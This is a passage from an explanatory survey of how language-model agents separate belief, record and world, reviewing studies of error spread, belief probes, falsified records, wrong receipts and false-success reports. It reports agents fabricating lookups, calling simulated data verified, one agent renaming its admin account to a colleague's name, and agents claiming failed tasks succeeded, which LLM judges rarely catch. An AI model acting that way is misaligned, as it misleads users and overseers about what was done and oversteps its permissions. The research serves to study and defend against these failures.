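- *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) reports that when an agent's tool call departs from the usual path to a solution, the next call is 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart from it too.

### Following errors through 95 failed runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, published in November 2026, traces how mistakes spread in less controlled conditions. The researchers studied 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, 88 of them from the attribution benchmark Who&When. They had the language model Claude read each run in full and fill in a 38-field form, recording where the earliest fault behind the failure entered, how it spread, whether anything contradicted it and how the agents responded.

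In the Who&When runs, that fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the visible failure came later by a median of 67% of the run's length. Of all 95 faults, 42% were poor decisions by agents that had adequate information. Another 26% were fabrications, such as a false claim to have looked something up, and 11% were observations that an agent misread or dropped. In ten runs, a manager gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task, so the agents doing the work never saw the real question.

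In 68 runs (72%), something in the text contradicted the mistake before the run failed. In 88% of those runs, the agent did not act on this evidence. Agents never mentioned it in 41 runs, and in 19 they acknowledged it and carried on. One agent asked to verify a list of nearby gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, and the agents responded in 34, usually by retrying or replanning. None of the responses fully removed the error. Typically, a new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the agents ended up in the same loop through different actions. A truth maintenance system is meant to prevent this by withdrawing a false belief along with the plans that depend on it.

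The researchers judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. They judged that an independent reviewer reading the neglected evidence could have helped in 74% of the cases, but they did not rerun any with one.

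Their most vivid example comes from outside the 95 runs, in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code, then copy the code and start a server. It was logged into the company chat as an administrator, and it renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent a different colleague the question, addressed to Alex, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes with no code copied and the account still under its new name. Waiting would have been reasonable if Alex had received the question. Two observations in the run showed that something was wrong, but the agent responded to neither.

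The percentages warrant caution for several reasons. The researchers have not yet measured how well Claude's annotations agree with those of human readers. Claude's choice of the original fault was within one step of the benchmark's human label in 59% of the Who&When runs. Claude also had to name the earliest fault that led to the failure, which favours early answers. Contradictions are easier to spot when the reader knows that the run failed.

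A sample of failed runs also cannot show how often agents catch and repair their mistakes. Suppose agents make one serious mistake in each of 1,000 runs, fully repair 900 of those mistakes, and fail only in the other 100 runs. A researcher who reads only the failed runs will find no full repairs. The finding that no response removed the error is therefore partly a result of how the runs were chosen. Even so, some of the sampled runs contain repairs. In 11 of them, Claude placed the source of the failure later than the human label did, mostly because the agents had repaired the labelled error and then failed because of another.

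Studies that include successes find that agents often recover from mistakes. In *ASIWorld* (2026), which tests agents in a simulated survival world, most agents eventually recovered from errors that the environment reported explicitly, though often after many attempts. They had more trouble when no error message prompted them to act. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites an older result for GPT-4 editing code with a system called SWE-agent. Its edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but this fell to 57.2% after a failed edit.

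## Do language-model agents keep belief, record and world apart?

A technician can read the courier robot's beliefs in its belief store. Most language-model agents have no such store, only a record of their run, which the model rereads before each step. Suppose a language-model courier calls a delivery tool, and the tool returns "parcel placed in room B" although the parcel is still in room A. The record now contains a false statement, but whether the agent believes it depends on where the agent's beliefs are.

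A language-model agent's beliefs might be in the record itself. In *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, Agiollo and Omicini (2025) survey agents that describe their surroundings in text and process that text to choose an action. They suggest treating this text as the belief base of a BDI agent. A to-do list in the record would then hold the agent's intentions. Anyone can inspect a record, but it also contains old observations, abandoned ideas and other people's claims. Usually nothing marks which of these the agent still accepts. In most of the 95 failed runs described earlier, the agent did not act on evidence available to it.

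The beliefs might instead be in the model's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it reads. The model could then treat the tool's message as doubtful without writing that down. Or a designer can add a separate store of beliefs that an ordinary program maintains, much like the courier robot's. An intention could also be a line of text, a state inside the network, or an entry that a program keeps until a release condition holds.

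### Four conditions for a belief

*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four conditions, each a matter of degree, that an internal state should meet to count as a belief.

| Condition | What it requires | How a candidate could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right about claims the model should know | It marks "Paris is in France" as false |
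| Coherence | It treats logically related sentences consistently | It marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true |
| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works for every subject | The method works for cities but not for numbers |
| Use | The model relies on it when producing text | Changing it makes no difference to the output |

The accuracy condition allows for false beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein compare identifying a model's beliefs to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. An interpreter starts with obvious matters, such as whether it is raining, and assumes that the speaker is mostly right about them. Once the interpreter can recognise the speaker's beliefs, the interpreter can find false ones.

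Researchers look for such states with a *probe*, a small separate model that tries to determine from the activations alone whether the language model represents a sentence as true. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes that did this with high accuracy, but their sentences contained no negations. When Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had apparently learned something that only coincided with truth in the original sentences.

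Burns and colleagues trained probes to give consistent answers, which doesn't require knowing which sentences are true. Those probes failed on sentences rephrased with negations. Consistency is too weak a test by itself, because a probe that detects what most Westerners believe can be about as consistent as one that detects what is true.

Marks and Tegmark altered the activations that seemed to represent truth and checked whether the model changed its verdict on a statement. This is better evidence that the model uses those activations than a probe's accuracy, because a probe can detect information that the model never uses. However, they also found that the pattern for truth differed between positive and negative statements about cities, which is weak evidence against the model representing truth in the same way across statements.

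Some critics argue that language models can't have beliefs because they only predict the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system is trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected humans for reproduction, and humans came to track the truth because it helped them reproduce. Similarly, a model might represent what is true because this helps it predict text. This answers the objection in principle, but Herrmann and Levinstein accept that it leaves open whether any model actually has such a representation.

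The four conditions also apply only to a single moment and don't specify how a model's beliefs should change during a conversation. Such changes matter a great deal for an agent that carries out a plan. A courier could meet all four at nine o'clock and still fail to update its belief that a door is open when someone shuts it.

### Sixteen questions about one patient

Herrmann and Levinstein doubted that anyone could find a model's beliefs from its behaviour alone. They pointed out that a model can't collect on a bet, and bets are a standard way to measure a person's confidence. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, nevertheless tested whether one number, interpreted as a degree of belief, could predict a model's answers to many different questions about the same case.

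In one of the three settings, the model answered 16 questions about each of 500 patients who might have chronic kidney disease. Some questions asked for a probability, and others asked whether to test the patient under a stated rule. Some of the rules were equivalent, such as testing if the probability of disease is above one third and treating a missed case as twice as bad as a needless test. The other settings were games of Werewolf, in which players try to identify a hidden opponent, and predictions of the results of social science experiments.

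Let *z* be the model's degree of belief and τ the threshold in the rule. To test whether predictions carried over to new kinds of question, Smolin and Wilder used the formula

logit Pr(act) = α + β(logit *z* − logit τ),

where logit *x* = ln(*x*/(1 − *x*)). Suppose α is 0, β is 3 and the threshold is one third. A model with a degree of belief of 0.5 should then order the test 89% of the time, and one with a degree of belief of 0.2 should order it 11% of the time. A larger β means that the model keeps more strictly to the threshold.

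For the most capable models, the inferred number ordered pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Less capable models were much harder to predict. Smolin and Wilder conclude that "belief" is a useful description of how highly capable models behave in these settings. The results do not identify anything inside the network, but that is no objection if having beliefs just means acting in a predictable, roughly rational way.

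They also let a model reason for a while, then had several copies continue separately from that point. The model's degree of belief changed meaningfully as it reasoned. A belief may therefore belong to one run of a model, with its particular record, rather than to the model in general. The language-model courier's belief about the door would be an example, because the model could not have learned in training whether somebody shut that door this morning.

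### A blue cup that is really red

In *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) studied how smaller models internally represent the difference between a belief and a fact. The models read sentences such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red", and then completed either "Anna thinks the cup is" or "In fact the cup is".

They copied small parts of the activations from one example into another to find which parts controlled the answer. One part acted as a *value slot*. Copying it from an example about a red cup into one about a blue cup changed the answer to "red". But it changed answers about reality almost as strongly as answers about Anna's belief, so the slot held a colour without marking whether it was the real colour or the one Anna believed. Another part, at the point where the model processes the question,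 acted as a switch. Copying it changed which of the two colours the model gave, without bringing in a colour from the other example.

The slot worked the same way when the model had to infer Anna's belief from what she had seen. Changing which event a character saw changed the inferred belief in 99% of cases. Steele and colleagues found this arrangement in three families of open models with about seven billion parameters. They used only a few sentence patterns and took no position on whether these states count as beliefs.

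In Steele and colleagues' experiments, "reality" means whatever the text presents as real. If the sentence "In reality the cup is red" were false, the model could not discover this from the text. The model can separate Anna's belief from the stated fact, but that is different from separating its own beliefs from the world. Steele and colleagues also report that the model rereads the value from the text each time it needs it. An agent built this way would depend heavily on what its record contains.

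### "What do I believe?"

A model can also fail to separate a user's beliefs from the facts. James Zou gives an example in Stanford's *Why AI still struggles to tell fact from belief* (2025). A user tells ChatGPT that he believes humans use only 10% of their brains, then asks what fraction he believes they use. The right answer is 10%, but the model instead explains that the claim is a myth.

Mirac Suzgun, Zou and colleagues tested 24 models on KaBLE, a set of 13,000 questions. The table gives the averages from Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025).

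| Measure | Models older than GPT-4o | GPT-4o and later models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in verifying true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in verifying false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop when "I believe that…" introduces a false belief rather than a true one | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop when "Mary believes that…" does so | 15.5% | 1.6% |

The newer models had almost stopped making mistakes about a third person's false beliefs, but had hardly improved on the user's own. Dolan (2025), in *Scientists just uncovered a major limitation in how AI models understand truth*, gives their accuracy as 95% for false beliefs held by a third person and 62.6% for those the user states in the first person.

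This gap makes it unlikely that the models can't represent a false belief, since they can do so for Mary. They may have learned to correct users' errors, and do so even when the user has asked something else. This would still be a fault in an assistant for a doctor or teacher, who often needs to know what someone wrongly believes. But the fault would be in how the model responds, and the test can't show whether the model has misunderstood the user.

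KaBLE's models are now old. Evidence on more recent ones comes from other tests, which measure somewhat different abilities.

- *Frontier models still lag behind humans at robust belief* repeats a 2023 test in which models read a conversation and work out who knows what. Models such as GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 did far better than the models of 2023, but worse than the graduate students in the original study. The rerun used 174 of the 870 sets of questions and a different grading method, so the comparison is approximate.
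- In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026), models had to act so as to give someone a particular belief. When the belief was false, GPT-5 succeeded about 80% of the time and people about 55%.
- *OmniToM* (2026) asked models to list what each character in a story believed. Some models answered every question about a story correctly but still credited a character with knowing about an event that happened while the character was away.

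Newer models can thus be very good at using other people's beliefs. The last result shows that a model can answer correctly while misrepresenting what a character knows, so tests that score only the answer can miss this error.

### A truthful note and a tidied record

Most of these tests use short texts that contain everything the model needs. Pakhomov and colleagues tested what happens when an agent's record disagrees with a world that the agent has changed. They stopped agents partway through a task, saved the exact state of the environment, edited either the record or the environment, and let another model take over.

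Their first experiment used AgentCE-Bench, in which an agent fills the empty squares of a grid, for example by choosing meals or venues for a weekly plan. It finds the right value for each square by querying tools. Pakhomov and colleagues took 319 saved states in which an agent had already put a wrong value in a square. They left that value in place and gave the next model one of four records:

- the original record, containing the mistake;
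- the original record with a neutral note from the user that contained no useful information;
- the original record with a truthful note from the user, which pointed out the mistake and gave the correct value;
- a falsified record, in which the agent appeared to have entered the correct value itself.

They then measured *recovery*, the share of the next few unfinished or wrongly filled squares that held the correct value when the model stopped. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 each continued from every combination of state and record, for a total of 2,552 runs.

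| Record | Recovery |
|---|---|
| original | 50.1% |
| original with neutral note | 50.6% |
| original with truthful note | 65.8% |
| falsified | 43.7% |

The truthful note raised recovery by 15 percentage points over the neutral note. The falsified record contained the same correct value but lowered recovery by 6 points compared with the original. This suggests that the models were not simply copying any correct value they could see, because then the falsified record should have helped.

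More likely, the model used the record as a list of what remained to be done. In BDI terms, the falsified record led it to believe that it had already achieved a goal, and all three commitment strategies allow an agent to drop an intention at that point. This fits the 2.3-point loss at the square the falsified record described, but Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for the 4.1-point loss at the other squares.

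The result matters for programs that shorten or tidy an agent's record. Removing a mistake from the record leaves its effects in the world and can hide the evidence the agent needs to repair them. The benefit of the truthful note is harder to get in practice, because somebody has to know the correct value. In a further experiment, a note with only the correct value produced most of the gain. A note that identified the wrong value without giving a replacement had no clear effect.

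The first limitation Pakhomov and colleagues give is that they did not vary the truth of the record separately from its apparent speaker. The truthful statement came from the user, while the false one appeared as the agent's own action. The difference might therefore arise partly because models give more weight to users than to their own past actions. Separating the effects of truth and speaker would require a false note from the user and a truthful correction within the agent's own actions, and the experiment included neither.

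The 24-step limit might also have affected the size of the difference between the two edits' effects, since 71% of the runs used all 24 steps. But it can't account for the whole difference, which was already 26 points after six steps, when over 92% of runs with each record were still going. At the end it was 22 points.

### When the receipt is wrong

The second experiment used AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday applications backed by a database. Pakhomov and colleagues stopped an agent just after it had changed the database. They varied the *receipt*, the message that reports whether an action succeeded, and separately restored the database to its state before or after the change. The table shows the share of whole tasks that GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 then completed, over 1,040 runs.

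| Receipt | Change absent from the database | Change present in the database |
|---|---|---|
| reports success | 28% | 49% |
| reports failure | 45% | 38% |

When the change was absent, a false success receipt cut task success by 17 points compared with a truthful failure receipt. When the change was present, the success receipt was true and raised task success by 10 points. Both receipts came from the environment and appeared in the same place in the record, so a difference in apparent source can't explain this result. However, only the failure receipt included an explicit statement that no data had changed, which may account for part of the effect.

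The models did not rely on receipts alone and must sometimes have detected from the database whether the change had been made. After a success receipt, they repeated the request in 53% of runs when the change was absent, but in only 10% when it was present. A false failure receipt could lead a model to duplicate a completed action, so a customer might pay twice if the action was a payment. In tasks where the original action had added a row to the database, Claude Sonnet 5 added it again in 51% of runs after a false failure receipt, compared with 4% after a truthful success receipt.

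Six more models continued from the same states, making eight in all. The effect of the receipt clearly depended on the database in seven of the eight at the usual 95% confidence level, and in six at the stricter 97.5% level that the researchers had chosen in advance. GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller model, showed no clear dependence at either level. A similar experiment on the AgentCE-Bench states found a much smaller effect, about 4 points, which was clear only for Claude Sonnet 5.

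Both experiments used states that the researchers had selected, so they don't measure how often a record and the world disagree. In AppWorld, all 72 successful changes in the original runs were in the database, so the researchers had to create the disagreement. But in AgentCE-Bench, the agent declared the task done in 1,074 of 1,350 original runs, and in 393 of those (37%) the world held a wrong value that a receipt had confirmed.

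Those receipts correctly showed that the agent had set a value, but they did not show that the value was right. Rao and Georgeff's logic makes a similar distinction between doing an action and succeeding at it. An agent that treats "value set" as "square solved" can therefore form a false belief even when the receipt is accurate.

### The same error under another name

How often a model flags a wrong claim can depend heavily on who appears to have made it. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, inserted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, into a model's own reasoning and asked the model to check its work. In other versions, they presented the same claim as a user message, a tool result or an entry in the system's memory. They counted how often the model explicitly identified the claim as wrong. The table gives the results for arithmetic problems.

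| Model | Only in its own reasoning | Also as a user message | Also as a tool result | Also as a memory entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

In 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task, at least one of the outside sources raised the rate by a statistically clear amount, between 23 and 93 percentage points. Repeating a claim might raise the rate just by drawing attention to it, so Chen and colleagues also tried repeating it within the model's own reasoning. This raised the rate by only 7 points for Qwen2.5-72B. Setting the claim apart with neutral markings raised it by up to 23 points, while labelling it as a memory entry raised it by 53.

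The models could often do the arithmetic, and in many cases they worked out the right answer again without mentioning the wrong claim. Changing the claim's apparent source made little difference to their final answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models had trouble treating a piece of their own reasoning as a separate claim that they could reject. Silently finding the right answer may not be enough for an agent, because if it has already acted on the wrong one, it needs to recognise the mistake to undo its effects.

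These figures may not apply directly to current agents. Most of the models are old, and each combination had at most 30 problems. Chen and colleagues chose those problems because the model had failed to correct the claim unprompted, and they wrote the errors themselves. Models trained to reason at length had less trouble. The increase was not statistically clear for gpt-oss-20B, and DeepSeek-R1 identified every error in a small test, whatever its apparent source.

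The apparent source of a claim also affects whether models accept it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) gave models conflicting claims from a user and another source. When the models changed their answer, they tended to side with whichever source the prompt presented as more trustworthy, even against the user. A user's false claim influenced them about as much when only a private grader would see the answer, so they were probably not just trying to please the user. It is reasonable to trust a calibrated instrument more than a passer-by, but an arithmetic claim such as 5 × 16 = 96 is false regardless of its source.

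### Reporting a success that did not happen

An agent that has not noticed its mistake may tell the user the task is done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this *false success*. For example, an airline's agent might announce a refund that does not appear in the database. Advani examined 9,876 customer-service runs, of which 1,730 had failed, by eight families of models.

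| Type of task | Failed runs | Agent claimed success | Agent admitted failure or handed over | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

False success accounted for 616 runs, or 36% of failures and 6% of all runs. Its share of failures ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's reasoning contained explanations of why the action should have worked, but no check of the database.

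In the telecom tasks, a simulated user could independently check whether the agent's actions had worked. This may be why false success was so rare there, but Advani treats the explanation as a hypothesis. The telecom tasks also differed in other ways. Advani identified false claims by searching for phrases such as "has been processed", and human readers agreed with the classification in 91.5% of 200 sampled cases.

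Advani also studied coding agents on AppWorld. These agents record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, and they recorded "success" in 76% of the failed runs that had an entry. This figure covers only two agent designs, all using older models, and excludes 3,120 runs that stopped without an entry.

A second language model does not reliably catch these false claims of success. Advani asked five models to judge whether customer-service agents had completed their tasks. At best, a judge rated a false success as more suspicious than a real one 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Judges tended to accept confident wording as evidence of success, and giving them the full task specification did not solve the problem.

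A simple statistical classifier, trained on the text of earlier runs, scored about 83% on new tasks. When each system could send 10% of runs to a human reviewer, the classifier caught 72% of false successes and the best judge caught 13%. But half of the classifier's alerts were false alarms, and it had to learn the vocabulary of each type of task. Neither method checks the database, where the missing refund would be obvious.

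An agent that falsely claims success may believe the claim, or it may be producing the usual closing phrase without representing the outcome at all. Advani's data can't distinguish these cases because they record what the agent wrote and what happened in the world, but not the model's internal state.

### Keeping beliefs outside the model

One way to deal with an unreliable record is to give the agent a separate belief store. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) describes a program that keeps a probability for every possible state of the environment. At each step, the language model receives these probabilities, but not the history of actions and observations, and chooses an action.

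The program updates the probabilities in two stages. If *b*(*s*) is the probability of state *s*, *a* the latest action and *o* the latest observation, it calculates

*b̄*(*s*′) = Σₛ T(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*), and then *b*′(*s*′) ∝ Z(*o* | *s*′, *a*) *b̄*(*s*′).

T gives the probability that the action leads from one state to another, and Z gives the probability of the observation in each state. Suppose the courier assigns a probability of 0.9 to the door being open, and there is a 10% chance that someone shuts an open door before the next sensor reading. The first stage lowers the probability to 0.81. If the courier's 80%-reliable sensor then reads "shut", the second stage lowers it to 0.52. Without the first stage, the result would be 0.69, because the program would have ignored the chance that someone had shut the door. An earlier version of Chattopadhayay and Halder's algorithm had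 this mistake.

They hide the history because two records can support the same conclusion but lead a language model to act differently, for instance if one is longer or worded differently. Hiding it should also prevent the self-conditioning effect, since the model no longer sees its earlier mistakes. They tested the system on a standard puzzle about a tiger hidden behind one of two doors and on a simulated computer attack. In both, they report better scores, more accurate probabilities and more consistent decisions.

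The strongest objection to many belief stores is that the language model still writes the beliefs. If the courier misreads "room D" as "room B" and saves "the parcel goes to room B", the mistake is now in the store as well as the record, and may become harder to correct. Chen and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B adopted a wrong claim from a memory entry in only 3% of cases by default, but in 70% when they added a single sentence instructing it to treat the memory as true and not to verify it. A designer who presents the store as the agent's authoritative beliefs could produce the same effect.

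Chattopadhayay and Halder avoid this objection by letting only the program update the store. But somebody has to supply the possible states and all the probabilities in T and Z, which is feasible for a puzzle with two doors and much harder for an office or a website. Many tools also return ordinary text, which has to be converted into an observation the program recognises. If a language model does the conversion, its mistakes can enter the store again. The designer could treat the model as another imperfect sensor and include its error rate in Z, if that rate is known.

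A probabilistic store would at least handle receipts more carefully than a record does. Suppose 90% of deliveries succeed, and the tool reports success after 99% of successful deliveries and 40% of failed ones. A success receipt then raises the probability of delivery from 90% to only about 96%, which leaves some reason to check. If a tool confirms every value it receives, its receipt should not change the probability that the value is right.

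BDI structure instead separates the agent's functions. Agiollo and Omicini describe a *belief revision function*, which checks new observations against existing beliefs, and a filter that turns some of the agent's desires into a consistent set of intentions. A designer can use a language model for one function and an ordinary program for the others. Agiollo and Omicini agree with the complaint that many builders of language-model agents now ignore such structures because the model seems to work without them. They argue that this harms software engineering, since explicit beliefs and intentions help people design and understand an agent. That is a good reason to use the structure, but it isn't evidence that the agent will make fewer mistakes.

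The clearest measured gains come from simpler additions known to be correct, such as Pakhomov and colleagues' truthful note and the correct counts in Serval's experiment. An agent's designer can get some of this benefit by having a program read the database after every change and write the result into the store. The program could detect a missing refund, but it could detect that the agent had entered the wrong meal for Tuesday only if it were also given the right one.
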